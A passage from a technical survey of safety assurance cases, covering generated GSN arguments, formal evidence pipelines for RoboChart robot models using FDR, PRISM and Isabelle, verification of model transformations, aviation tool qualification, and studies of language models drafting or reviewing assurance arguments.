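| Reasons that do not fit the claim | 16 | The author states the bad inference as a rule |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | Symbols get their meaning from ordinary words |
| Missing key evidence | 5 | The checker cannot know which evidence is important |
| Irrelevant premises | 5 | The author adds a rule that makes them count |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The checker cannot know whether a list is complete |
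| Wrong conclusion | 3 | The author asserts a premise that the evidence does not support |
| Treating a property of the parts as a property of the whole | 2 | The checker cannot know how the parts interact in reality |

The camera evidence for obstacle detection belongs in the first row. The tool followed its procedure correctly but still produced a bad argument.

Graydon also worries that fewer people would be able to read the argument. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors often have no training in formal logic, yet they need the safety case to make decisions. Researchers who generated safety cases from proofs admitted that converting the proofs directly produced far too much detail. Graydon warns that formal notation could make systems less safe if it leads readers to make more mistakes than the checker finds.

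One supporter, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued that machines should check whatever logic they can so that experts have time for the questions that need judgement. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs, but he accepted that the benefit was a hypothesis and called for experiments. Denney and Pai, who developed AdvoCATE, expected reviewers to save time by examining a short pattern instead of the long argument generated from it. A reviewer who read only the pattern could find errors in it, but would miss a badly chosen piece of evidence in one branch of the generated argument.

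Besides catching errors of logic, generating the argument from system models can also help avoid what Hawkins and colleagues call "cartoon arguments", which follow a common pattern but contain too little detail about the actual system. Taking the details directly from the models avoids copying mistakes and shows where information is missing. Resolute also attaches an ordinary English sentence to each formal claim, which partly answers the concern about readers. Resolute's detection of the route around Decrypt supports generation better than any of the formal checks in Graydon's survey, because it exposed a mismatch between the design and the claim. It was a demonstration, though, and does not show how often engineers would otherwise overlook such a route.

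Reviewers miss some structural faults, such as the misplaced assumption in the GSN standard's example. Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) write in *OntoGSN* that keeping assurance cases current still takes substantial effort, and that poorly managed cases create false confidence. They store GSN arguments as a graph that engineers can query, for example to list every goal without evidence.

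Graydon proposed experiments that could settle part of the dispute. One group of volunteers could fill in patterns by hand while another used a tool, and researchers could compare their errors and the time they took. Other volunteers could read a formal and an informal version of the same argument and answer questions about it. Hawkins and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Ramakrishna and colleagues showed that their programs can generate an argument, but none ran such a comparison.

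## Generating formal evidence from models of robot software

A generated argument still needs evidence to support its lowest-level goals. *Generation and Verification of Executable Assurance Case by Model-based Engineering* (Yan, 2022) outlines a plan for a doctorate at the University of York on automating both the argument and its formal evidence. The hazard-table method in the previous section deals mainly with the argument. For the evidence, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that turns a written requirement into a formal check, runs the check and records the result in the assurance case.

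The pipeline starts from a design in RoboChart, a state-machine language for robot control software. A RoboChart model contains one or more controllers, and engineers draw the controllers' behaviour as state machines. The model also contains a robotic platform, which lists the events, variables and operations that the physical robot provides to the software. Every diagram has a precise mathematical meaning, and a program called RoboTool translates the diagrams into the input languages of verification tools.

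### One requirement from start to finish

One of the case studies is an industrial painting robot that uses high voltage to charge paint particles, which then fly to the earthed workpiece. A spark could ignite the paint in the air. The robot's high-voltage controller runs on a 24-volt supply and regulates the voltage to match a set point. Requirement SR1_2_1 is that the set point must go to 0 when the 24-volt supply is off. At the start, the assurance case contains a placeholder where the evidence should be:

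```
Goal         The software implements SR1_2_1
 +- Goal     FDR verifies SR1_2_1
     +- Solution     (placeholder)
```

First, an engineer rewrites the requirement with a template in Kapture, a requirements tool. The template has the form "When … occurs, … shall also be seen", and the engineer fills the gaps with events from the model:

```
When  mod_sys::ext_pow24VStatus.in.Power_Off  occurs,
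      mod_sys::ext_setPoint.out.0             shall also be seen.
```

Here `mod_sys` is the name of the model, `in` and `out` show whether the software receives or sends the event, and the last part is the value. The engineer also enters one traceability link to the requirement and another to the goal about FDR.

In the second step, a generator selects the matching assertion template and inserts the two events. The result is in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it can perform. With *off* for the first event and *zero* for the second, the assertion in textbook notation is

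Spec = CHAOS(Events) Θ_off (RUN(off) △ (zero → Spec))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Spec | The name of the process that describes all permitted behaviour |
| Events | Every event in the model |
| CHAOS(Events) | Any event may occur in any order, and the process may stop at any time |
| Θ_off | The left-hand process runs until *off* occurs, and then the right-hand process takes over |
| RUN(off) | *off* may occur again, any number of times |
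| △ | The left-hand process runs until the right-hand process performs its first event and takes over |
| zero → Spec | *zero* occurs, and then the process starts again from the beginning |

Spec permits any event while the power is on. After the power goes off, it permits only another *off* or a *zero*, and *zero* lifts the restriction. The generator adds the statement that the model refines Spec, which means that Spec permits every sequence of events the model can perform.

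Third, RoboTool translates the state machines into CSP, and the model checker FDR compares them with Spec. In a sample report on a set-point check, FDR explored 210,022 states and 4,674,325 transitions and returned "true".

Finally, another program reads the report, finds the requirement's identifier in the report's title and follows the traceability link to the goal about FDR. It replaces the placeholder with a SACM evidence record that contains the tool, the claim and the result. If the report has several rows, all must be true.

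The program also adds failed checks to the case, with the result "false". It attaches them to the goal with the same kind of link as successful checks, so only the recorded result distinguishes them in the argument. Yan and colleagues therefore assume that an engineer will review the case before it goes to the certification authority.

### What the generated assertion permits

The template looks like plain English, but its formal meaning is less obvious. The definition of Spec gives these answers for five possible sequences:

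| Sequence of events | Does Spec permit it? |
|---|---|
| *off*, *zero* | Yes |
| *off*, *off*, *zero* | Yes |
| *off*, set point 50 | No |
| *off*, then nothing more | Yes |
| *off*, output switched off, *zero* | No |

The fourth sequence is the most worrying because it shows that a controller that freezes when the power fails, leaving the set point at 50, satisfies the assertion. Spec restricts which events may come next but does not force any event to happen. Yan and colleagues say the template is for events that must eventually follow, but they acknowledge in an appendix that a closely related version does not enforce this.

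The fifth sequence is harmless, but it would fail the check because another event comes between *off* and *zero*. Engineers can avoid this by hiding events that are irrelevant to the requirement.

A different template, for deadlines, solves both problems. It adds an event, *tock*, which marks one unit of time. If the deadline is one unit, the specification permits one *tock* after *off* and then no more until *zero* occurs. In the model of a frozen controller, time would continue to pass, so a second *tock* would occur and FDR would report a violation. The template also hides every event except *off*, *zero* and *tock*, so switching off the output first does not cause a violation.

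For a fire hazard, the deadline version is the better choice. An engineer who reads only the English could easily pick the weaker template, although the researchers write that choosing is not difficult because the templates are distinct. FRET, a similar requirements tool from NASA, provides interactive diagrams that help users check whether a requirement means what they intend. It does not produce CSP assertions, but Yan and colleagues suggest it as an alternative way to enter requirements about probabilities and temporal order.

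### Why the pipeline needs three tools

FDR works by exploring every state a model can reach, so it needs a finite number of states. It also has no way to calculate probabilities. The pipeline therefore sends some requirements to two other tools:

| Property | Tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | FDR | The set point goes to 0 after the power goes off |
| Deadlines | FDR | A robot records an obstacle's location within one time unit of detecting it |
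| Reachable states, termination, deadlock and endless internal activity | FDR | A planner can reach the state in which it makes a plan |
| Probabilities and expected amounts | PRISM | The chance of an empty battery is below 0.5 |
| Conditions on all paths or on some path | PRISM | On some path, the robot never gets stuck |
| Deadlock in models that FDR cannot handle | Isabelle | A safety monitor that uses real numbers always has a next step |

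PRISM is a model checker for systems that make random choices. It explores a system's states and calculates how likely the system is to reach them. It can also add up quantities along the way, such as the number of moves a robot makes before its battery is empty.

Isabelle is a theorem prover, so it can prove properties of infinitely many states at once. Suppose an underwater vehicle in a certain mode can take one transition if its speed is below 3 and another if its speed is at least 3. The two conditions cover every possible speed, so the vehicle can always leave that mode. If the second condition were "above 3", a vehicle travelling at exactly 3 would be stuck. Isabelle can determine by logic whether the conditions cover every speed, which a program cannot confirm by testing speeds one at a time because there are infinitely many.

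Yan, Foster and Habli (2023) apply this idea to a whole state machine in *Automated Compositional Verification for Robotic State Machines using Isabelle/HOL*. They translate each transition into an operation with a precondition and an update, then prove that every reachable state satisfies the precondition of at least one operation. The proof can rely on invariants, such as a fixed relation between a sensor reading and the status calculated from it, but users usually have to supply these invariants.

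### The four case studies

Yan and colleagues tested the pipeline on twelve requirements for four robots:

| Robot | States and transitions in the model | Requirements | Tool | Time to generate assertions and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | 8 and 11 | 3: probability, expected amount, existence of a path | PRISM | 0.10 s |
| High-voltage controller | 7 and 10 | 4: three on the order of events, one on a reachable state | FDR | 0.36 s |
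| Underwater vehicle monitor | 5 and 18 | 1: no deadlock | Isabelle | 0.67 s |
| Unscrewing robot | 25 and 35 | 4: order of events, reachable state, no deadlock, no endless internal activity | FDR | 0.18 s |

The times are averages over ten runs and exclude verification, which can take far longer. The researchers report that none of the twelve requirements was violated. They describe the models as relatively small and plan to try larger ones.

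The mail delivery robot serves eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. The first requirement is that its probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each office. PRISM confirmed this for all eight. The checks took about 40 seconds each and five and a half minutes in total.

Passing all eight checks is weaker evidence than it appears. A robot with an empty battery cannot move, so it can run out at only one office, and the probabilities for the eight offices add up. If each were 12%, every check would pass, but the robot would run out of power 96% of the time.

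The other two requirements are also weak. One is that the robot must make more than eight moves on average before its battery is empty. The battery starts with 20 units and each move uses one, so on this description the robot cannot empty it in fewer than 20 moves. The other is that there must be some path on which the robot never gets stuck, which could be true of a robot that nearly always gets stuck. The top goal is that the robot delivers the mail, and the pipeline cannot detect how little these requirements support that goal.

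Besides SR1_2_1, the requirements for the high-voltage controller are that the actual voltage follows the set point, that the output goes to 0 when the supply is off, and that the controller can reach its normal operating state. The last requirement is useful because any requirement about normal operation would be trivially true if the controller could never operate normally.

This case is also the best evidence that such checks find real faults. Murray, Sirevåg and colleagues (2022), in *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification*, modelled the same controller, which belongs to an ABB robot. An earlier version of its software sometimes failed to follow the set point, even though it had passed certified quality procedures, including static code analysis, unit and component tests, and tests of the whole robot with real paint. Formal verification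 detected the errors, and the corrected version satisfied all the safety properties.

The **underwater vehicle monitor** is the mode-switching safety controller from the previous section. Its positions and speeds are real numbers, which FDR cannot handle, so the researchers used Isabelle. In the 2023 study, the deadlock proof took about 20 seconds.

Other proofs about the monitor were harder. Yan and colleagues verified three requirements about its modes and speeds, each of which needed 18 smaller proofs, one for the initial state and 17 for the operations. Some took more than 20 minutes and others timed out until the researchers improved the underlying library. One proof that had timed out then took about 90 seconds. The 2026 pipeline uses Isabelle only to check for deadlock.

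The unscrewing robot removes screws from laptop screens and adapts when it finds new types of screw. FDR checked that one component always returns a camera image when one is requested, and that the planner can reach the state in which it makes a plan. It also checked the planner for deadlock and for endless internal activity. These checks don't cover whether the robot identifies screws correctly.

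### A deadlock in a robot's planner

*Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL* (Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer proof method from the same group to the planner of a TurtleBot, a small mobile robot that must keep navigating after an unexpected sensor failure. The planner uses a minimum and a maximum rotation to choose how far to turn.

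The deadlock proof failed, so the researchers used a second program to find out why. It found that the planner had no available transition when the minimum was −1 and the maximum was 0. The researchers corrected the conditions on the transitions, and the proof then succeeded.

The proof assumes that the minimum never exceeds the maximum, and the corrected planner can still deadlock if other software breaks this rule. An evidence record with only a tool, a claim and the result "true" would omit that condition. Whoever writes the safety case has to add it as an assumption or, better, as a claim about the other software that needs its own evidence.

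The proof also treats every event a transition waits for as available, so it can't detect a planner that waits forever for a message another component never sends. The researchers plan to extend the method to complete state machines and controllers.

### How far the checks scale

A model checker can have to explore far more states than the diagram shows. The mail robot's diagram has eight states, but PRISM had to explore 643,972, because situations that differ in details such as position and battery level count as separate states. Each additional variable can multiply the total, so one with 100 possible values could raise it to more than 64 million.

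Engineers can reduce the number of states to check by simplifying the data. For one check of the high-voltage controller, Murray and colleagues replaced real-valued voltages of up to 90,000 volts with the whole numbers 0, 1 and 2. This is reasonable for checking whether the software passes on a new set point, but it cannot reveal an error that occurs only at, say, 73,000 volts.

Simplifying a model does not always make it small enough for FDR to check. Yan and colleagues replaced the underwater monitor's real numbers with five integers, but the state space was still too large. Isabelle proved the original version free of deadlock in about four seconds. For the most complex models, they found that FDR could be 100 times slower than Isabelle. However, FDR needs no invariants from the user, and the 2023 study recommends it for early prototypes and theorem proving for more exhaustive checks later.

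### The work that remains manual

Entering a requirement in Kapture takes Yan and colleagues five to ten minutes. They estimate that without the pipeline, an expert engineer would spend three to ten minutes writing the assertion and one or two updating the assurance case, or four to twelve minutes in total. By these figures, the pipeline saves little or no time at first. The estimates come from the researchers' own experience, not from a controlled comparison.

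The pipeline is more useful to engineers who don't know CSP, since an assertion like Spec is easy to get wrong. It should also save time after a design change, because the team can rerun the existing requirements. Users still have to know the model well enough to give each event its full name and direction, and a wrong name could produce a valid check of the wrong event.

Engineers also have to investigate failures themselves, because RoboTool's report lists the failed assertions but does not include a counterexample. To find one, they must open FDR, PRISM or Isabelle. They also still have to attach Isabelle's results to the assurance case by hand.

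The nine requirement templates cannot express some properties, such as those that nest one probability inside another. Conditions that involve calculations with several variables do not fit the CSP templates, though engineers can often express them for PRISM. Someone who knows the verification tool must write a new pair of templates for each new kind of requirement.

### From the model to the robot

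The goal in the assurance case is that the software implements SR1_2_1, but FDR checks only the RoboChart model. A programmer could introduce an error when turning the model into code, and FDR's result would still hold for the model. A more accurate goal would be that the model satisfies SR1_2_1. *ACCESS* argues that proving properties of a formal model is never enough to assure a system, and recommends combining such proofs with an assurance case.

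For the painting robot, the case would need several other claims alongside the one FDR can check:

```
When the 24-volt supply fails, the high voltage falls to a safe level
 +- In the model, the set point goes to 0        FDR
 +- The deployed code behaves like the model     code proof or tests
 +- The software detects the supply failure      sensor evidence
 +- The voltage falls when the set point is 0    hardware analysis
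```

The pipeline provides no evidence for the last three. Murray and colleagues address part of this gap with a platform mapping, which defines how physical quantities correspond to events in the software. In their mapping, the software receives "on" if the supply measures between 18 and 24 volts, and "off" otherwise. If a faulty sensor kept reporting 20 volts after the supply had failed, the software would never receive "off". It would leave the set point unchanged and still satisfy SR1_2_1. The researchers explicitly assume perfect sensors, so the safety case would have to justify that assumption separately.

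A claim about actual voltage needs a model of the hardware, because the software sends only a control signal. A transformer and a chain of voltage-doubling circuits turn that signal into high voltage. Murray and colleagues modelled these parts in Simulink, an engineering simulation tool, and used a verification tool for Simulink to establish how the output responds to the input. They then combined the result with the RoboChart model in FDR.

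The combined property is that the actual voltage stays within 30% of a new set point, starting three seconds after the change. For a set point of 60,000 volts, any voltage between 42,000 and 78,000 would satisfy this property. This guarantee is looser than the 2026 case study's wording, "the actual voltage follows the set point", but it covers the hardware as well as the software.

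## Checking the transformations and other tools that write the argument

In the painting robot's assurance case, FDR's result depends on RoboTool's translation and on the program that copies the result into the case. A fault in either could produce a false claim even if the design model is accurate.

### A rule that drops a hazard

Suppose the shuttle's hazard log also records which protection system covers each hazard:

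| Hazard | Level | Protection system |
|---|---|---|
| H1, failure to brake for a pedestrian | 4 | Emergency braking |
| H2, hard braking without cause | 2 | Plausibility check |
| H3, doors open while moving | 3 | None yet |

An engineer wants each goal to mention both the hazard and its protection system, and writes this rule:

```
for each Hazard h and ProtectionSystem p where h.protection = p
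    create Goal "p sufficiently mitigates h", traced to h
```

The rule creates goals for H1 and H2. H3 doesn't match, so the rule creates no goal for it and reports no error. The argument looks complete but omits H3, the only hazard that nobody has dealt with.

A check of the argument alone cannot find this fault, because the diagram obeys every rule of GSN and contains no trace of H3. The constraint that catches it has to connect the log with the argument:

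```
context Hazard
inv: Goal.allInstances()->exists(g | g.tracedTo = self)
```

*Verification of Model Transformations*, by Lano, Kolahdouz-Rahimi and Clark, defines several properties a transformation should have. Syntactic correctness means that a valid input always produces an output that conforms to the target metamodel. Semantic preservation means that chosen properties of the input still hold in the output, for example that a level 4 hazard leads to a level 4 goal. Semantic correctness means that the program establishes the specified relation between input and output. If the specification requires a goal for every hazard, the faulty rule is syntactically correct but not semantically correct.

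The program must also terminate. A rule that adds a supporting goal below every goal would match its own output and run forever. Finally, the program should be confluent, meaning that its result does not depend on the order in which it applies its rules. Otherwise, two runs on the same log could produce different arguments.

Semantic preservation covers only the properties that somebody has listed. When Lano and colleagues convert class diagrams into database tables, the output no longer shows which class each attribute came from. That is acceptable for their purpose, but a similar loss in a safety argument could matter. Their proofs also assume a valid input, so they recommend checking the source model separately.

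### Testing

The easiest method is to run the transformation on sample inputs and inspect the results. This exposes the faulty rule only if the test log includes a hazard without a protection system, such as H3, so the tester has to think of the situation that the rule's author overlooked.

A second implementation can provide the expected output. *Architecture Models Refinements for Software Development of Critical Real-time Embedded Systems* (2019) describes a program that converts transformations from ATL, a widely used rule-based language, into another notation. To test it, the researchers ran the original and converted transformations on the same inputs and checked that the outputs were identical. *Verified System Development with the AutoFocus Tool Chain* (2012) combines a theorem prover with a model checker, and treats any difference between their results as a sign that one of the generators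 is faulty. This comparison misses faults that both generators share, for instance because the engineer who wrote them both misread the specification.

### Contracts that hold for every input

Engineers write a contract for the transformation, such as "for every hazard in the log, the argument contains a goal traced to it", and use a tool to try to prove that the contract holds for all possible hazard logs.

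*Well-Behaved Model Transformations with Model Subtyping* (2017) cites two earlier ways to verify ATL transformations against OCL constraints. One uses Alloy, which checks all models up to a chosen size, so a larger model might still violate the constraints. The other uses SMT solvers, which determine whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. But ATL can express any computation, so no tool can decide every property of every ATL transformation.

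Lúcio (2026), in *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations*, avoids this problem with a more limited language, DSLTrans. Its rules run in a fixed sequence of layers, so they always terminate. They can only add elements to the output, and they cannot test whether something is absent. For a large class of these transformations, Lúcio proves that if a contract fails for any input, it also fails for one with at most K elements, where

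K = p × (1 + (m − 1) × r × d) × (a + 1)

| Symbol | Meaning | Hazard example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Elements in the larger of the contract's two patterns | 1 |
| m | Most elements that a relevant rule matches | 2 |
| r | Number of relevant rules | 1 |
| d | Depth of dependence on earlier rules | 0 |
| a | Further elements that one element requires | 1 (each hazard needs a level) |

For the faulty rule, K is 1 × (1 + 0) × 2 = 2, so a solver only has to examine logs with up to two elements. It will find a counterexample that consists of one hazard and its level, with no protection system.

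Lúcio tested 899 contracts for 29 transformations, and 400 of the contracts came from two artificial stress tests. The tool proved 552 contracts, found counterexamples to 345 and left two undecided. Many of the contracts were meant to fail and others required more than the transformation was meant to guarantee, so not all 345 counterexamples reveal bugs. One of the hardest contracts, for a transformation from class diagrams to Java, had an initial bound of 735 elements. Further optimisations cut the effective bound to 6, and the proof took about six minutes.

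The theorem applies only to contracts that require something to exist. It can show that every hazard has a goal, but not that each hazard has only one goal or that no goal refers to a deleted hazard. The restricted language also excludes some useful rules, such as one that marks every goal without evidence as undeveloped, because that rule would have to test for absence. The proof covers only the rules, so the program that executes them still needs testing.

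### Proving the tool or checking its output

Engineers can also write the proof themselves in a proof assistant such as Coq, which checks every step. *General Automation in Coq through Modular Transformations* (2021) distinguishes certified transformations, which come with a proof that all their outputs are correct, from certifying transformations, which generate a separate proof for each output.

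Certifying even a simple transformation can take thousands of lines of proof code. *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps* (2011) explains that engineers who want to prove a refinement between whole models must first describe the structure of those models in the theorem prover. It cites one success, a certified transformation from class diagrams to database tables. *Architecture Models Refinements* describes an attempt to automate such proofs. Its prototype was meant to calculate what an input must satisfy for the output to meet a given condition, but it could not handle realistic examples.

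Checking each output is usually easier than proving the transformation correct. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes unproved programs that rewrite other programs and generate a proof that the new version equals the old one. If a bug changes the meaning of a program, Coq rejects the proof.

For the hazard log, a short script could count the goals traced to each hazard after every run and reject the argument unless each count is exactly one. Unlike Lúcio's theorem, this check covers uniqueness, and it also catches faults in the program that executes the rules. However, the script relies on traceability links recorded by the transformation. If a second goal about H1 were linked to H3, the count for H3 would be correct even though the argument had no goal about H3. The script should therefore also compare each goal's text with the name of the linked hazard. Even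 then, a successful check applies only to the output of that run.

The script may also contain a bug, and so may any program that checks it. *From Event-B to Verified C via HLL* (2016) describes how engineers limit this regress. Their tools generate C code from a model in a formal language called HLL, translate the code back into HLL, and prove that the two versions behave identically for every input. The developers divided the verification tools into small, independent components and built the most critical ones, which set up the comparison and check the finished proof, to the highest integrity levels. The much more complicated program that searches for the proof needs less scrutiny, because the proof checker would reject an invalid proof. Some parts of the generated code fall outside the comparison and need other kinds of verification.

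The chain of checkers therefore ends with a program small enough for people to review and test thoroughly. They still have to trust the computer it runs on, which falls under what the McMaster group calls computational assurance.

### Tool qualification in aviation

In aviation, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 base the rigour of a tool's qualification on what could happen if the tool were wrong. They define five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator could insert an error into an aircraft's software, so a generator for the most critical software needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 takes about as much rigour as developing the flight software itself. A test tool that can only overlook errors needs TQL-5.

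This gives developers a financial reason to check outputs. *Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes a tool that generates code to pass data between a drone's systems. Its developers are working on automated verification that traces each section of code to its source in the interface definition. If this succeeds, they plan to seek TQL-5, for use in software up to level C, the third of five levels of criticality. A generator for level C software would need TQL-3 if its output were not verified.

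Qualification applies to a particular version and use of a tool, so changing either can require more work. The rules also classify tools by their effect on airborne software, and a program that writes safety arguments doesn't produce any. A company could still apply the rules by analogy. If assessors rely on the generated argument to identify every hazard, a transformation that omits one is as dangerous as a faulty code generator. Assessors can place less trust in the tool if they check the argument against the hazard log themselves.

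### Drafting arguments with language models

A large language model can also draft an argument, but it has no transformation rules that engineers could prove correct, and it may produce different output for the same request. Engineers can therefore only test the model and check its output. The studies below used models from 2025 or earlier. Far more capable models have since replaced these, so the reported error rates are out of date, but the studies' difficulties in measuring quality also apply to newer models.

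An early example, *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023), used language models to divide goals into subgoals and translate them into formulas. Solvers then checked whether the subgoals implied the goal, and users could correct both the goals and the formulas. The generated cases were 50% to 80% similar to cases written by people. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) used GPT-4 to recreate three published safety cases, including one for a car's lane management system. The results were moderately accurate and close in meaning to the originals.

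Similarity of text does not show whether the argument holds together. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, therefore also compared the links between elements. They took 217 cases generated by GPT-4o in two earlier studies and matched their elements with those of the human versions:

| Source of the generated cases | Human elements with a match | Agreement on links (F1 score, maximum 1) |
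|---|---|---|
| First study, 32 cases | 99% | 0.18 |
| Second study, 185 cases | 75% | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that generated cases capture content more reliably than structure, but their figures support this only weakly. The published definition of a match sets no minimum similarity, so a generated case can score well just by having enough elements. In the first study, the generated cases averaged 16 elements and the human ones 11.5, so nearly every human element would have a match regardless of the text. The original data also contained no links, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards.

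*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) raises a more basic objection to such comparisons. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, eight of which tested how well the models performed. Many of the tests had a model reproduce a published example that was older than the model, so the answer may have been in its training data. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of this shows that language models can write full safety arguments in any field.

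They also doubt that automation would save much money, because most of the work is thinking about the system rather than typing. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, similarly suggests that the struggle can lead to a good case and better-informed decisions. Engineers currently have to justify using AI, but Bloomfield expects the burden of proof to shift, so that they may have to justify not using it.

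### Generating objections to an argument

Language models may be more useful for finding weaknesses in an argument than for writing it. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step between them. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reports on 171 defeaters that a model generated for two assurance cases, covering an adaptive cruise control system and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers rated whether each defeater explained what the problem was, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered.

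About 52% were specific on all three points, and about 5% could not be repaired, for example because they were incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to those cases. Roughly 30% of all the defeaters in that study came only from the model, and 23% came only from people.

Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of language models, because a mistaken objection creates false doubt rather than false confidence. Dismissing it takes an engineer some time. Viger is right as long as engineers continue their own search. If they treated the model's list as complete, they would miss the defeaters that only people found and would have false confidence. Graydon and Lehman add that some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ordinary failure conditions that a safety analysis should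 already cover.

It is also hard to say what makes a defeater good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two reviewers' ratings of the same defeaters, which they count as 172. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| What the reviewers rated | Cruise control, 75 defeaters | Collider, 97 defeaters |
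|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where the problem lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers disagreed less than the negative value suggests. They gave the same rating to 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%. The value is negative because both gave most defeaters the top rating, so they would have agreed on 57% by chance. Still, if two experts agree this little, a figure such as "52% specific" depends heavily on who does the rating.

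Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to replace the reviewers. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 and describe its ratings as more objective, but the test is weak. They used defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about, where every "what" and "why" rating was either 1 or 2 out of 2. A program that always gave a 2 would therefore match one of the reviewers in every disagreement, and the classifier gave a 2 in 169 of its 184 ratings. Against each reviewer separately, its scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.69. It would be of little help to a team that wanted to filter out vague defeaters.

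### Reviewing whole cases

*LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on reviewing whole assurance cases. The four cases concerned an infusion pump, a messaging server, a lane management system and the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts other vehicles' paths. With four review criteria, three kinds of prompt and five runs each, the models produced 960 reviews.

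One researcher rated all the models' reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 1.95 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (worst), when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review. The study had no expert reviews for comparison, so it does not show how often a model and a human reviewer would find the same faults. The models also rated the assurance cases, but agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict (kappa between −0.16 and 0.15).

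The four models made some simple mistakes. The infusion pump case used the label G3 for two goals, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the first lacked support, but Gemini reported that both did. All four models sometimes missed duplicate labels and undeveloped goals, though a short script can find both every time.

Conventional tools have the opposite weakness. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), they can check an argument's structure but give limited help with its content and evidence. It therefore makes sense to use a script to check for problems with labels, loops and missing links, and to ask the language model whether the evidence is relevant.

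### A checker behind an unreliable generator

Generated arguments could be made safer in the same way, with a language model drafting the argument and a deterministic program accepting or rejecting it. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) proposes this kind of verification loop for safety-critical code written by AI.

Checking the generated argument works for any property that the checker can decide, and the generator's reliability no longer matters for that property. For example, if a script confirms that every hazard in the log has exactly one goal, it makes no difference whether a proven transformation or an error-prone language model generated those goals. An unreliable generator only causes the checker to reject more drafts.

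The danger lies in what the checker is asked to check. Suppose the claim is that the shuttle stops within two seconds of a pedestrian appearing, and a language model translates it as

braking time ≤ 2 seconds

In the earlier wet-road example, braking alone takes exactly 2 seconds, so a solver correctly confirms the formula, which covers only braking. The claim is still false, because detecting the pedestrian brings the total to 2.4 seconds. *Trusta* lets people correct its formulas for this reason, and that review is as important as the proof.

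If a model revises its draft until the checker accepts it, the remaining errors can become harder to see. The final version will have no missing goals or broken links, so any errors left will be ones the checker cannot detect. Reviewers may also read the argument less carefully because it looks tidy.

No checker can determine on its own whether a test was demanding enough or whether the hazard log is complete. A program can confirm that a brake test passed and is newer than the latest design change. It can also compare the test speed with the shuttle's top speed, if someone has specified that check. People still have to decide which conditions matter, and they need to review a language model's suggestions as they would a colleague's.

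Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a language model is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They call for experiments that measure how well people and the model perform together. They also suggest comparing this with a cheaper alternative, in which engineers do the work themselves using a checklist of common defeaters.

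## Verifying controllers that contain a learned component

In the cruise control example, the safety claim depends on Sensor 1 always reporting a distance d* shorter than the true distance d. Suppose the manufacturer replaces this sensor with a camera and a neural network that estimates the distance from each image. In tests, the estimate is below the true distance in 99.9% of frames. The chain of inequalities requires d* < d in every frame, so it no longer proves that the car is safe. At 10 frames a second, engineers should expect 36 violations in the 36,000 frames processed each hour.

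One possible remedy is to make Fun2 use the shortest of the last three readings, after correcting the older ones for the car's movement. The result is then too long only if all three are too long. If errors were independent, the probability that any three consecutive frames are all wrong would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about once in 28,000 hours of driving.

But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so their errors are correlated. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving time, and the network is wrong in 10% of foggy frames and never wrong in clear weather. The overall error rate is still 0.1%. In fog, however, the probability that three readings in a row are wrong is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. That gives 36 cases per foggy hour, or about one every three hours of driving overall, which is 10,000 times the rate from the first calculation. Even this estimate is optimistic,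 because it assumes that errors within the fog are independent. A network that fails to recognise an oddly shaped trailer will probably fail again a tenth of a second later.

### The refinement condition that fails

Replacing the abstract sensor with a camera and a network is a refinement step that changes the input from a distance to an image. The step violates the "stronger postcondition" rule because one reading in a thousand is not a valid output of the original sensor.

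Further training might reduce the error rate, but it could not prove that the condition holds. A proof would have to cover every valid input, and nobody has a formal definition of a valid image of a car 88 metres away. The image also depends on the car's shape and colour, the weather, the position of the sun and the dirt on the lens. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that networks typically learn from labelled data without any formal requirements.

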